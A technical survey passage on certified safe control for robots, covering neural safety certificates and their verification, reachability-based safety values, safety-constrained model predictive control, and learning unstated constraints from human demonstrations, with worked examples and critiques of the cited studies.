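*Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy* describes a method that doesn't need a model of the dynamics. It combines reinforcement learning with an energy function, which is low in safe states and which a safe policy can always keep from rising. Two loops run at different levels:

- The inner loop trains the policy to earn reward without letting the energy rise, using the multiplier method.
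- The outer loop adjusts the energy function so that increases become rarer.

A robot that drives towards a forbidden zone and brakes at no more than 1 m/s² shows why the outer loop is necessary. Let d be its distance from the zone and v its speed, and let the energy be E = kv² − d, with E ≤ 0 counting as safe. Under full braking, E changes at a rate of v(1 − 2k). With k = 0.3, E rises at 0.4v even when the robot brakes as hard as it can, so no amount of policy training helps. The outer loop has to raise k. At k = 0.5, E stops rising, and kv² is exactly the braking distance. A larger k also works but makes the robot keep further away than it needs to. (The example isn't from the paper.)

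The paper proves that the policy and the energy function converge to local optima, meaning solutions that small changes can't improve. In the tests, the trained policies didn't violate their constraints. The researchers checked the energy functions numerically, which is weaker than a proof for every state. The method also doesn't certify that the robot reaches its goal, only that it stays safe, because the task is still a reward to maximise.

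### Why a low loss isn't a proof

Training drives the loss towards zero only at the sampled states. If a certificate fails in 0.1% of the state space, a set of 500 random states has a 61% chance of missing the faulty part, and the loss can then be exactly zero.

A proof about a controller may not hold for a close imitation of it. *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations* (2025) trained a network to copy a controller that is guaranteed to lower V at every state. In simulation, V sometimes rose slightly under the copy, mostly when V was already small.

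Checking a condition on a grid of points can prove that it holds everywhere if the points are close enough together. If the checked quantity changes by at most L per unit of distance, and no state is further than r from a grid point, then a condition that holds with a margin of L × r at every grid point also holds at all the states in between. Jin and colleagues used this method with 500 points and a margin of 0.0001. Their drone has six state variables, so a grid of 500 points has fewer than three values per variable, and some states are at least 0.35 from the nearest point. The margin would be enough only if the checked quantity changed by less than about 0.0003 per unit. That is very unlikely, so the check doesn't prove that the drone's certificates are valid.

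#### Searching for counterexamples

A formal verifier checks whole regions of states at once. For the robot on the line with u = −2x and V = x², the condition is −3x² ≤ 0. If x is anywhere between 1 and 2, the left side is between −12 and −3, so one calculation shows that the condition holds for every state in that interval.

Neural networks are harder to check. Many of them consist of units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. If we know which units have positive inputs, the network is a linear function and the check is easy. The verifier therefore splits the problem into cases according to which units have positive inputs, and uses bounds like the one above to dismiss large groups of cases at once. It either proves that no state violates the condition, returns a state that seems to violate it, or runs out of time.

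Counterexample-guided training puts the verifier in a loop:

1. Train the controller and the certificate until the loss on the current samples is zero, or close to it.
2. Ask the verifier for a state that violates a condition.
3. If it finds one, add that state and some states near it to the samples, and train again.
4. Stop when the verifier proves that there are none.

Adding nearby states helps because the networks' outputs vary smoothly across states, so a violation at one state usually means there are violations around it. If only one state were added, training could correct the violation at that state alone.

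The loop may never finish, since correcting one violation can create another. Running out of time doesn't show that no certificate exists, because a larger network or another starting point might have worked. Some reported violations are false alarms, because dReal works with a small numerical tolerance. This matters near the goal, where V and V′ are both close to zero, so Liu handles a small region around the goal separately, with a linear controller.

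### Certificates that allow for disturbances

A real robot never moves exactly as its model predicts. Wang, Wu and Singh therefore trained certificates that still hold if a disturbance of limited size shifts the robot's state after each step (*Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, 2026).

Their tasks are of the reach-while-avoid type: the robot has to reach a goal region and avoid an unsafe region until it gets there. A single function V covers both requirements:

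- V is at most 1 at every starting state.
- V is more than 1 at every unsafe state, by a fixed margin.
- At every other state with V ≤ 1, one step of the controller lowers V by at least ε, unless the robot is already at the goal.

V starts at 1 or less and only falls, so the robot can't enter an unsafe state, where V is above 1. V also has a lower limit, so it can't keep falling by at least ε per step forever, and the robot must eventually reach the goal. If the limit is 0 and ε is 0.01, this takes at most about 100 steps.

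The robust version requires V to fall by ε whichever state the disturbance pushes the robot into. Wang and colleagues tried different ways of training for this. One searches for the disturbance that raises V the most and trains on it. Another requires V to fall by an extra margin, based on how steep V can be. A third limits how steep V can be. For example, if an undisturbed step lowers V by 0.01 and V changes by at most 2 per unit of disturbance, disturbances smaller than 0.005 can't stop V from falling.

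They tested the methods on a simulated pendulum with two state variables and on a spacecraft docking task with four. The certified disturbance in the table is the largest for which the verifier could prove the conditions, averaged over five training runs. The success rates are averaged over two trained models and come from 10,000 starting states, with disturbances chosen at each step to raise V.

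| Training | Pendulum: certified | Pendulum: success at 0.01 | Docking: certified | Docking: success at 0.03 | Docking: success at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0042 | 39% | 0.0086 | 41% | 34% |
| Worst disturbances | 0.0081 | 89% | 0.0124 | 51% | 17% |
| Extra margin | 0.0062 | 69% | 0.0154 | 100% | 86% |
| Limited steepness | 0.0072 | 70% | 0.0163 | 100% | 83% |

All three methods increased the certified disturbance on both tasks, but in the five-run averages, none reached twice the standard value. The paper's headline figure of "up to 4.6 times" comes from a comparison in which the standard pendulum certificate did unusually badly.

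Random disturbances of 0.05 caused no failures with any method, including standard training, so tests with random noise alone would not have revealed the difference between the methods. But the search for bad disturbances used each method's own V, so it may have been more effective against some methods than others.

Wang and colleagues don't report verification times separately, but they allowed 12 hours for the whole loop of training and checking. The loop finished after three to nine rounds in the docking runs for which they report the number. One run, with a very strict limit on steepness, didn't finish in time. They varied how much weight training gives to counterexamples. A higher weight was meant to speed up the loop, but the highest weight gave a docking success rate of 23% at 0.05, compared with 45% for the lowest, perhaps because the networks fitted the counterexamples too closely.

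### What limits the size of a proof

Each additional state variable makes the check much harder. A grid with 20 points per variable has 400 points for a pendulum, 64 million for a drone with six variables and about 8 × 10¹⁶ for one with 13. The same growth makes training harder, as *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) points out, because most methods sample evenly from the whole state space. A neural-network verifier avoids the grid but must account for the on-off combinations of the network's units. The certificate network used by Wang and colleagues has only 112 hidden units, which is tiny by current standards, but up to 5 × 10³³ combinations. Sum-of-squares methods have handled systems as large as the 13-variable drone, but they need polynomial dynamics.

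One way round this is to split a large system into parts. In *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026) give each robot in a group its own V, h and controller. The controller and h take as input only the states of that robot and a few neighbours, so the verifier can check one robot at a time.

The conditions also let robots make room for one another. With two robots, they might be

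V₁′ ≤ −1.5V₁ + V₂ and V₂′ ≤ V₁ − 1.5V₂

If V₁ is 1 and V₂ is 4, V₁ may rise by up to 2.5 per second, so the first robot may back away from its goal for a while. But V₁ + V₂ must fall by at least 2.5 per second, and both robots eventually arrive.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method in simulation on four wheeled robots moving in formation past three obstacles, and on a platoon of vehicles following a leader. In the platoon, the certified controller increased the average time to collision from 27.4 to 27.9 seconds compared with the original controller, which they had trained by reinforcement learning. Its tracking error was 12% higher, so its main advantage over the original is the proof.

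Training and verification together took 37 minutes for three vehicles and two hours for six, but ran out of time for 30. Zhou and colleagues then reused the three-vehicle platoon's controllers and certificates for 30 and 300 vehicles, without further training or verification. They justify this with a theorem about systems whose parts have the same dynamics and the same neighbourhoods.

The theorem as stated doesn't cover this case, because it matches each vehicle in the new platoon to a different vehicle in the verified one, so the new platoon can't be the larger of the two. Reusing the certificates in a longer platoon can also fail. Suppose each vehicle's V may change at a rate of at most −1.5 times its own value plus the values of the vehicles directly in front and behind. This forces all the values to zero in a platoon of three vehicles but allows them to grow in a platoon of six. A vehicle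 in the middle has two neighbours, which together can raise its V faster than the −1.5 term lowers it. The vehicles at the ends have only one neighbour each, but in a longer platoon they are too few to make up for this. These numbers aren't from the paper, and its certificates may well pass for 300 vehicles. An engineer can find out by checking the weights for the longer platoon, which takes far less time than verifying the networks again.

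The proof for three vehicles also has a weak point. The verifier uses neural networks that approximate the vehicles' dynamics, and the conditions include a margin for the approximation error. Zhou and colleagues base this margin on the largest error they measure on a grid of points. The error could be larger between those points, so the margin is not formally guaranteed, unlike the rest of the check.

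## How can a controller foresee a conflict before it is unavoidable?

A robot that can brake at no more than 1 m/s² needs 2 m to stop from 2 m/s, so a rule that checks only the present distance to an obstacle detects the danger too late. The controller has to determine which states still leave a way to avoid a collision and, if there are several ways, which one is best for the task.

### States that leave no way out

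*Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) defines an inevitable collision state as one from which every path the vehicle can follow eventually passes through a forbidden state. An aeroplane can't stop in the air, so it may enter such a state far from any rock face, when a valley becomes too narrow to turn round in. (Constraints that robots infer from demonstrations can also turn out to describe these states rather than the collisions themselves.)

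A safety value function marks these states. Let m(x) be the safety margin in state x, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The safety value S(x) is the smallest margin the robot will reach from x onwards if it does everything it can to keep that margin large. For a robot driving straight at a wall,

S = d − v²/2

where d is the distance to the wall in metres, v is the speed in metres per second, and v²/2 is the braking distance at 1 m/s². At 2 m/s, S is 1 m when the wall is 3 m away and −1 m when it is 1 m away. Failure is unavoidable exactly when S is negative. All other states form the largest safe set, which is the one a perfect safety filter needs.

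On an open floor, S also accounts for swerving. Suppose a robot must stay 50 cm from the centre of a pillar and is moving at 2 m/s along a line that passes 40 cm from it. When the robot is 1.2 m from the forbidden zone, it can no longer brake in time. But if it accelerates sideways at 1 m/s², it never comes closer than 64 cm to the centre. A rule based on braking distance would classify a violation as unavoidable from this state, although the state's safety value is at least 14 cm.

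If time advances in steps, the smallest margin occurs either now or later, so

S(x) = min{ m(x), best over all u of S(next state) }

A computer can start with S = m and apply this equation repeatedly to a grid of states until the values stop changing. This approach, called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, also provides an emergency controller that, in every state, picks the action whose next state has the best safety value. *Reachability-Guided Sequential Quadratic Programming-Guarded Model Predictive Path Integral* (2026) uses this controller to keep a robot inside the safe set.

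### Safe but short-sighted

The safety value shows whether a robot can stay safe, but not how much staying safe will hinder its task. Suppose the goal lies behind a U-shaped shelf, 4 m deep, with its open side towards the robot. The task controller drives straight at the goal at 1 m/s. The robot can stop anywhere inside the U, so even a perfect safety filter doesn't intervene until just before the back wall. Driving round the shelf takes 14 s from the entrance but 18 s from the back wall, because the robot has to drive out again first. If the controller keeps heading straight for the goal, the robot never gets out.

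Each correction by the filter was right, but the mistake was to enter the U. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance with a Control-Constrained Formulation* (2024) attributes such short-sightedness to the way engineers build these systems, since they often ignore the safety requirement while designing the task controller. The alternative is to look for the best complete route among the safe ones:

minimise the total of c(x) from now until time T, plus a final cost, subject to m(x) ≥ 0 at every moment until T

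Here c(x) is the cost per second, such as the distance from the goal. In this constrained optimal control problem, safety is a hard constraint, unlike in the methods that limit average violations. The cost covers the whole run, which it does not in a filter.

The problem is hard to solve directly because whether an action is allowed now depends on everything that can happen afterwards. The 2024 paper uses the safety value to turn the condition on future states into a condition on the present action. The robot may take only actions that keep it in the largest safe set, and the paper proves that this new problem is equivalent to the original. Solving it requires two calculations, one for the safety value and one for the best cost under the restricted actions.

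### Turning the cost into a budget

Another method puts both requirements into one value function. It gives the robot a cost budget z and asks whether any way of driving is both safe and within the budget. Define

W(x, z) = best over all ways of driving of min{ z − total cost, smallest margin }

If W is zero or more, some way of driving meets both requirements. If W is negative, none does.

For example, a robot can reach a loading bay by three routes. The shortcut takes 6 s but would cut 0.2 m into a forbidden zone. The main aisle takes 9 s and keeps a margin of 0.3 m, and a wide detour takes 14 s and keeps 0.8 m. If the cost is the travel time, different budgets give these results:

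| Budget | W | Route that achieves it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 s | −0.2 | Shortcut |
| 9 s | 0 | Main aisle |
| 12 s | 0.3 | Main aisle |
| 20 s | 0.8 | Wide detour |

The smallest budget for which W isn't negative is 9 s, the time the fastest safe route takes. With a smaller budget, the robot may take an unsafe route, and with a much larger one it becomes needlessly cautious. W compares seconds with metres, so the choice of units affects what the robot does when the budget is wrong, but not the budget at which W reaches zero.

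Two separate value functions would not reveal the conflict in this example. The fastest route takes 6 s and the safest keeps a margin of 0.8 m, but no single route does both. An engineer who checked each requirement alone would think a budget of 6 s was sufficient. The joint function gives 9 s, so the conflict adds 3 s, which the controller can calculate before the robot sets off.

The budget has to be part of the state because it shrinks as the robot uses it. After 3 s in the main aisle, the robot has 6 s left and needs all of them. In general, z falls at the rate c(x). Adding z to a robot's two position coordinates gives a system with three variables, so a grid calculation takes much more computation.

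### Training a network to satisfy an equation

Tayal, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *A Physics-Informed Machine Learning Framework for Safe and Optimal Control*, replaced the grid with a neural network. They built on a result from 2013, which shows that W is the only continuous solution of a certain equation. With their signs reversed to match the definition above, it is

min{ max over all u of W′, m(x) − W } = 0

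where W′ is the rate at which W changes as time passes, the robot moves and the budget shrinks. The equation requires both terms to be at least zero and one of them to be exactly zero. The term m − W can't be negative because the smallest margin of a run can't exceed the present one. If W is below m, whatever limits the robot still lies ahead, and the best action keeps W constant. The braking robot shows the same pattern: under full braking, d and v²/2 both fall by v metres per second, so S doesn't change. At the final time T, W is simply the smaller of the present margin and the remaining budget minus the final cost.

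Training needs no recorded runs, because the loss measures how far the network's output is from satisfying the equation. Tayal and colleagues computed this loss at 65,000 random combinations of time, state and budget, and added a term for the condition at time T. They started with times close to T, where the answer is known, and gradually extended the range back to the start. Methods that train a network on a known equation are called physics-informed.

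Once the network is trained, the controller searches for the smallest budget for which W isn't negative and takes the action with the largest W′. Calculating W′ requires knowing the robot's dynamics.

#### Correcting the network's errors

The network may rate a start as safe although its own policy would fail from there. Tayal and colleagues corrected for this by raising the threshold for W slightly above zero. They drew 300,000 random combinations of state and budget that the network accepted, simulated the policy from each one, and counted the failures. They then used conformal prediction to turn the count into a statistical guarantee. In a test with a boat, the threshold could stay at zero, and they could claim with near certainty that at least 99.9% of the accepted combinations were safe. The claim would have held even with nearly 200 failures in the 300,000 simulations.

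The 99.9% guarantee applies to randomly drawn budgets, but in use the robot always starts with the smallest budget that the network accepts. That budget is at the edge of the accepted set, where a small error in W is most likely to matter, so the guarantee doesn't automatically apply to actual runs.

A similar check compared the cost the network predicted with the cost its policy achieved. For the boat, the two differed by at most 13.6% of the maximum cost in 99% of states. This shows that the network predicts its own policy's cost fairly well, but not that the policy is close to the best possible one. Tayal and colleagues also computed the true solution for the boat on a grid, and the typical difference was about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 14.8.

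#### From a boat to five robots

The boat had to reach an island without hitting two boulders. In the middle of the river, the current was up to twice as fast as the boat, so the boat could steer but not stop. A boat drifting straight at the smaller boulder can avoid it only by starting to steer at least about a third of a unit from its edge. In another test, which had eight state variables, a vehicle followed a moving target between five obstacles. In the last, which had 20, five robots had to reach their goals without colliding.

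Tayal and colleagues compared their physics-informed policy with model predictive path integral control (MPPI), MPPI followed by a barrier filter, and a reinforcement learning method with a penalty for unsafe states. MPPI simulates thousands of random action sequences at every step and favours those with the lowest cost. The table gives the share of runs without a violation and the average extra cost relative to the physics-informed policy.

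| Method | Boat | Vehicle | Five robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-informed policy | 100% safe | 100% safe | 100% safe |
| MPPI | 89% safe, 33% extra cost | 72% safe, 18% extra cost | 90% safe, 148% extra cost |
| MPPI with barrier filter | 100% safe, 51% extra cost | 100% safe, 42% extra cost | 100% safe, 192% extra cost |
| Reinforcement learning with penalty | 76% safe, 8% extra cost | 66% safe, 101% extra cost | Some collisions, 164% extra cost |

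The filtered controller was as safe as the physics-informed policy in all three tests but much slower, as expected of a short-sighted method. The comparison with reinforcement learning is less informative because the learner's reward subtracted a fixed 100 points for an unsafe state, so the penalty couldn't increase when violations persisted. The costs are also averaged only over safe runs, so the averages for different methods may come from different starting points.

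All three tests were short. The policies planned 1 or 2 s ahead, which covered the whole task for the boat and the five robots. The vehicle followed its target for 6 s by applying its 1 s policy repeatedly, and it stayed safe in the runs shown. But a policy that plans only 1 s ahead could still steer the vehicle into a dead end that takes longer than that to reach. *A Robust Physics-Informed Machine Learning Framework for Safe and Optimal Control* (Tayal, Singh and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to uncertain conditions and tests it on physical robots.

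#### Learning the same function from recorded data

*EpiFlow* (Tayal, Tayal and Prakash, 2026) learns a joint value function W from a fixed set of recorded runs, without a known model of the dynamics. The budget becomes a target for the total reward. The output of a network trained this way tends not to depend on the target, because the equation for W has the same form as the one for the safety value S alone and the target enters it only indirectly. The network then learns S instead of W, and the resulting policy is safe but does not pursue the task.

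To prevent this, EpiFlow adds a penalty whenever W exceeds either the best achievable reward minus the target or the best achievable safety value. No policy can exceed either limit, because adding a second requirement never makes the first easier to meet. These limits alone would allow the impossible 6 s budget in the loading-bay example, so they can support the joint equation but not replace it. EpiFlow reports competitive rewards and close to zero violations on simulated boats and standard safety benchmarks. Without a model, it can learn only about situations similar to those in its data.

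### Planning half a second ahead

A robot arm with seven joints has 14 state variables, and its task may change from hour to hour. Training a new joint value function for safety and performance for each task would take too long. Model predictive control (MPC) avoids this by planning while the robot moves. At each step, the controller optimises a short sequence of actions, carries out the first one or few, and plans again from the new state.

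The plan has to be short so that the computer can finish it in time. For a robot moving at 2 m/s, a 0.6 s plan covers at most 1.2 m. The controller therefore detects no problem until a wall is 1.2 m away, but the robot needs 2 m to stop.

*Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap by also requiring the last state of every plan to have a safety value of at least zero. If the wall is 2.5 m away, driving on at 2 m/s would end the plan 1.3 m from the wall, with a safety value of −0.7 m. The planner rejects this plan and has to include some braking.

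With an exact safety value function, a robot that starts in the safe set can always find an allowed plan. It can follow the rest of the previous plan and then add actions that keep it in the safe set. Such actions must exist because the previous plan ended in that set. The length of the plan therefore no longer limits how far ahead the controller checks for safety.

A short plan still limits how far ahead the controller looks for performance. At 1 m/s, a robot with a 0.6 s plan would still enter the U-shaped shelf, since it can stop safely anywhere inside. To avoid the dead end, the planner needs an estimate of the cost remaining after the plan ends. *Reachability-Guided Sequential Quadratic Programming-Guarded Model Predictive Path Integral* describes such a final cost as a standard part of short-horizon planning. If the estimate is just the distance to the goal, it leads the robot into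 the shelf.

#### Tests on a loaded arm

Wang and colleagues simulated an arm with weakened motors that had to move a heavy load past a cylinder. They trained the safety value function on the reachability equation and on example solutions from an optimiser. The smallest margin of a run is hard to optimise because it depends on a single moment, so the optimiser instead minimised the sum of exp(−αm) over the run, where m is the margin at each moment. The smallest margins dominate this sum. With α = 100 per metre, for example, a moment with a 10 cm margin counts about 22,000 times as much as one with 20 cm.

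The table gives the share of 100 runs without a collision. The filter used the same safety value function as the constrained planner.

| Length of plan | Planner alone | Planner with filter | Planner with safety value constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 s | 53% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.32 s | 70% | 83% | 81% |
| 0.40 s | 81% | 88% | 84% |
| 0.48 s | 83% | 90% | 84% |
| 0.60 s | 84% | 82% | 88% |

The safety value function helped most when the plan was short. But putting it into the planner was no safer than using it in a filter, and the small differences between these two columns could be chance. The constrained planner brought the arm slightly closer to its goal than the filter did for every plan length except the longest. These averages again leave out runs with collisions, so the two averages at each plan length don't cover the same starts.

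The constrained planner still collided in 83 of its 500 runs. In 72 of these, the optimiser had failed to find a plan that met the safety value constraint, although the arm was still in the learned safe set just before. The learned function changes steeply in places, which makes it hard for a gradient-based optimiser to handle. Requiring a larger safety value as a precaution can make matters worse, because the optimisation problem becomes even harder to solve.

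On a physical arm that had to avoid a virtual obstacle, the constrained planner was safe in 8 of 10 runs, the filter in 4 and the planner alone in 3. The difference was larger than in simulation, but ten runs are too few to measure it.

### When the learned safe set has gaps

The argument that an allowed plan always exists fails if the robot can't stay in the learned safe set. Making the set smaller doesn't necessarily help. For instance, suppose a designer cautiously accepts only states with the wall at least 2 m away and a speed of at most 2 m/s. All these states are safe. But a robot exactly 2 m from the wall and moving toward it at 2 m/s leaves the set at once, even if it brakes as hard as it can and stops just short of the wall.

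In *Beyond Terminal Constraints*, Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) tested 100,000 states near the edge of a learned set for a robot arm. For 0.91% of them, their solver found no way to stay in the set. When the arm was allowed to leave the set and return later, the share fell to 0.02%. For a second set, for an arm with one more joint, the shares were 0.72% and 0.07%. Some of these cases may be failures of the solver rather than of the set.

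These figures suggest requiring only that some state in each plan, not necessarily the last, lie in the safe set. Suppose the last state of a 45-step plan is in the set. One step later, the robot can reach that state in 44 steps, so the planner requires step 44 of the new plan to be in the set, then step 43 of the next plan, and so on. It also keeps trying to end each plan in the set. When it succeeds, the required step moves back to the end of the plan. Lunardi and colleagues call this a receding constraint. A variant solves a separate problem for every possible step and chooses the plan that reaches the set latest.

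If the step at which the plan must be in the safe set is about to arrive, the controller stops the arm. The set contains only states from which the arm can come to rest within 45 steps, so the controller calculates a stopping movement from the state where the plan reaches the set. This works even if the arm can't stay in the set, provided every state in it really allows a stop, the model is accurate, and the calculation finishes in time. In the simulations, the calculation took less than one 5 ms step in 99.8% of cases.

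Lunardi and colleagues ran 400 simulations of an arm reaching for a point near a ball and the ground:

- With a plan of 75 ms and no safe set, the arm failed in almost 70% of runs.
- When every plan had to end with the arm at rest, it never failed, but with the longer 225 ms plan its cost was still more than 30% above the best possible.
- With the receding constraint, a 225 ms plan and a safety margin of more than 30% on the learned speed limits, it failed in less than 2% of runs, and its cost was about 18% above the best possible.

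With a margin of 10% or less, performance was about 15% worse than the best possible, so most of the additional safety required little loss of performance. The group also tested the receding constraint on a physical arm that followed a box in a person's hand while the person tried to lead it into obstacles. The arm stayed within its limits. However, the controller planned each step from the arm's predicted position instead of its measured one, because friction in the joints disturbed the feedback. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well the method works when the arm deviates from its predicted position.

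### What foresight costs

Most of the computation for these networks happens before the robot moves. The boat's value function took 122 minutes to train, compared with 390 minutes for a grid with 210 points per variable. Computation time can grow quickly with the number of joints. Lunardi and colleagues spent about 10 hours generating data for an arm with four moving joints and 72 hours for one with five. Using a learned safety value also slows planning while the robot moves. Wang and colleagues report an average of about 30 ms per plan, compared with 10 to 23 ms for the planner alone. Each plan had to be ready within 40 ms.

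A safety value also depends on the model. If a wet floor reduces the robot's braking from 1 to 0.8 m/s², the robot needs 2.5 m to stop from 2 m/s. At 2.2 m from the wall, the old function still gives a value of +0.2 m because it doesn't account for the floor, but the true value is −0.3 m and a collision is already unavoidable.

Small mismatches between the model and the robot may do no harm. Wang and colleagues trained a safety value function for an arm carrying 6.8 kg and saw no effect on performance when the physical arm carried 7.5 kg. But in simulations by Lunardi and colleagues, failures increased with the error in the assumed masses of the arm's links, and compensating for this required extra safety margins around obstacles. Building each margin into the controller would have meant training a new network, so they shrank the obstacles in the simulator instead. A factory can't shrink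 its real obstacles, so moving a shelf would mean training a new network.

An outside force can also push a robot into a state from which no plan satisfies the constraints. A planner with hard constraints then returns no command. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) solve a second problem that allows violations but minimizes them. Allowing violations doesn't by itself guarantee that the robot returns to safety, so they also make the constraints slightly stricter for later steps of the plan and put a barrier function on the last step. The planned violation then shrinks from step to step, and the robot returns to the region from which it can plan safely, as long as nothing pushes it out again.

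For a robot that is 1 m from a forbidden zone and moving at 2 m/s, this means braking even though it can't avoid entering the zone. It crosses the boundary at 1.4 m/s, stops 1 m inside and drives back out. If the zone is a safety distance around a worker, the recovery may prevent an injury. If the boundary is a wall, the robot still hits it, but at 1.4 m/s instead of 2 m/s.

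## How can safety and task requirements be learned from people and data?

All the methods so far need someone to write down the safety rule, or at least to say what counts as a failure. Many household rules are never written down. Someone who asks a robot to clear the table is unlikely to add that it must not break the plates. The robot could learn such rules by watching what people avoid, but their behaviour doesn't show why they avoid it.

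### Forbidden or merely unpopular

Suppose a robot watches a person walk from the sofa to the door ten times. The direct route is 6 m and crosses a carpet, but each time the person takes an 8 m route around the carpet. The carpet may be an antique that nobody is allowed to step on, or the person may just prefer not to walk on it in dirty shoes.

A ban on crossing the carpet explains all ten walks. A penalty for crossing it also explains them if the person minds crossing as much as walking an extra 3 m, because the detour adds only 2 m. A hundred more walks of the same kind wouldn't help the robot choose between the two explanations.

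Whether the robot learns a ban or a penalty matters once the detour is long. Suppose a new cupboard blocks the usual way round, leaving a shortest detour of 20 m. A robot that has learned a ban takes the detour, and if there is no way round, it never reaches the door. A robot that has learned a penalty of 3 m crosses the carpet. Crossing breaks a safety rule if the carpet is an antique, but if the person was only thinking of their shoes, the detour wastes 14 m on every trip.

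The informative walks are therefore those where avoiding the carpet adds a lot of distance. If the person walks 20 m to avoid it, the penalty for crossing must be at least 14 m. A penalty of 15 m would also fit, however, and no number of detours can prove a ban, but a single crossing rules one out unless the person made a mistake.

### A game between policies and a constraint

Inverse constraint learning infers an unstated constraint from demonstrations that respect it. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) assumes a known task reward and learns both the constraint and the policy. If the demonstrator passes up behavior that would earn more reward, the method assumes that a constraint forbids that behavior.

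Kim and colleagues describe the learning process as a game between one player who chooses the policy and another who chooses the constraint:

1. Start with a guess at the constraint, a function c that assigns a cost to each state and action.
2. Train a policy to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its expected total cost no higher than the demonstrator's. This is a constrained decision process, with the demonstrator's cost as the budget.
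3. Choose a new c that makes the policies trained so far look as costly as possible compared with the demonstrator.
4. Go back to step 2.

In the carpet example, the first policy takes the direct route across the carpet because nothing forbids it yet. The demonstrator never crosses the carpet, so step 3 gives it a high cost, and the next policy goes around it.

Kim and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, at least one of the constraints leads to a policy that earns as much reward as the demonstrator and violates the true constraint hardly more often. The learned constraint may still be wrong, because two constraints that differ only in places the demonstrator never visits fit the data equally well. The proof covers only the expected total of violations and doesn't account for errors from having only a few demonstrations.

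In their first experiments, a simulated four-legged robot had to run while staying within either a speed limit or a boundary line. The algorithm found the true limit when it searched only among simple linear constraints on the relevant variable. When the researchers added random errors to the demonstrators' actions, the learned constraint was no longer exact, but the resulting policy was as safe as the demonstrators and earned more reward.

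### Why everything untried looks forbidden

Many learning algorithms give a policy a bonus for varying its actions, so that it keeps exploring. Such a policy occasionally visits every place it can reach, including a corner of the room that the demonstrator had no reason to enter. Step 3 favours a constraint that forbids the corner, because that constraint makes the policy look worse than the demonstrator. The constraint may eventually forbid everything that wasn't demonstrated. A robot that has only seen someone walk from the sofa to the door would then not be allowed to water the plants in the corner.

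Kim and colleagues address this with demonstrations of several tasks that share one constraint. They train a separate policy for each task, using its known reward, and choose a single constraint that fits all the tasks. If one demonstrator walks into the corner to water the plants, a constraint that forbids the corner would penalize that demonstrator too. The constraint ends up forbidding the places that the policies enter but no demonstrator does.

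They tested this in a maze whose walls the simulated robot could walk through, losing one point per step. Each of the ten tasks was to reach a different cell on the far side. A constraint learned from one task included walls that didn't exist and would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then combining them also failed. When the algorithm learned from all ten tasks together, it approximately recovered the real walls. However, the demonstrations came from policies trained with information about the walls, so the test doesn't show how well the method works with the habits of real people.

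Recovering a constraint exactly takes far more data. It requires as many sufficiently different demonstrators as there are combinations of state and action, and the constraint must limit what each of them does. For a floor of 100 squares with four possible moves, that means 400 demonstrators. Kim and colleagues also prove the more practical result that, with enough randomly drawn tasks, the learned constraint works well on average for new tasks from the same source.

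Extra tasks show where people don't go, but not necessarily how firm the rule is. Someone who mildly dislikes the carpet may avoid it on all ten tasks. A mere dislike would carry the same penalty on every task. The method instead assumes the rule is firm, and lets the penalty for violating the constraint differ between tasks. On the original walk, a penalty worth just over 2 m is enough to keep the robot off the carpet. With the 20 m detour, the penalty must exceed 14 m, so the method raises it.

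*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 result by Hugessen and colleagues that, for certain kinds of constraint, learning the constraint from only one task is equivalent to learning a reward.

A method by Lindner and colleagues (2023) works even when the reward is unknown. It treats all unseen behaviour as unsafe and restricts the robot to mixtures of the demonstrated behaviours. Kim and colleagues object that such a robot may do very badly at a new task because it can only replay old behaviour.

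### A constraint that belongs to one robot

A driver who never hits a tree also never enters a state from which hitting it is unavoidable. Safe demonstrations therefore can't distinguish the tree from this larger set of states. Qadri and colleagues prove that inverse constraint learning recovers the larger set if the learning algorithm is perfect and the demonstrations cover every state the driver can safely visit. As before, the method is given the rewards and learns the constraint.

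They tested this with two simulated cars and a round obstacle of radius 1, using about 200 demonstrations. Both cars roll forward at a speed of 0.6 unless the driver intervenes. The driver of the agile car can change that speed by up to 1.5 in either direction, and the driver of the sluggish car by up to 0.7. A disturbance can also push either car at up to 0.6 along each axis of the floor.

With these numbers, the two cars need different constraints. If the sluggish car points straight at the obstacle, it can reverse at only 0.1, so a push of 0.6 can carry it into the obstacle. The agile car can reverse at 0.9, which is faster than the strongest possible push of 0.85. The agile car's learned constraint nearly matched the obstacle, while the sluggish car's was noticeably larger. Both resembled the sets that Qadri and colleagues calculated directly, with some errors where there were few demonstrations.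 They point out that earlier researchers mostly used agile robots, for which the constraint and the obstacle are nearly the same.

The result matters when engineers want to reuse a constraint on another robot. Suppose the demonstrations come from the earlier robot, which needs 2 m to stop from 2 m/s. The learned constraint forbids it from being within 2 m of a wall at that speed. A new robot that brakes four times as hard could stop in 0.5 m, but the old constraint would still keep it 2 m away, making it safe but needlessly slow.

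Transferring a constraint in the opposite direction can be dangerous. A constraint learned from the robot with better brakes allows a speed of 2 m/s at 1 m from the wall, but the other robot can't stop in time from there. Engineers therefore can't use the learned constraint directly as a safe set for a less agile robot. They first have to find the states from which that robot would inevitably violate it.

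Under the assumptions of Qadri and colleagues, transferring the learned constraint reduces performance only if the new robot is more agile than the demonstrating one. They assume that any state from which the more agile robot is bound to fail also dooms the less agile robot. A less agile robot that stays safe never enters such a state anyway, so the learned constraint doesn't restrict it further. Their claim that the less agile robot may still be too cautious if the demonstrating robot was only moderately agile therefore doesn't follow from their assumptions.

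They also suggest finding the obstacle itself by collecting demonstrations from several different robots, learning a constraint from each, and keeping only the states that all the constraints forbid. They haven't tested this.

### Learning from safe behaviour alone

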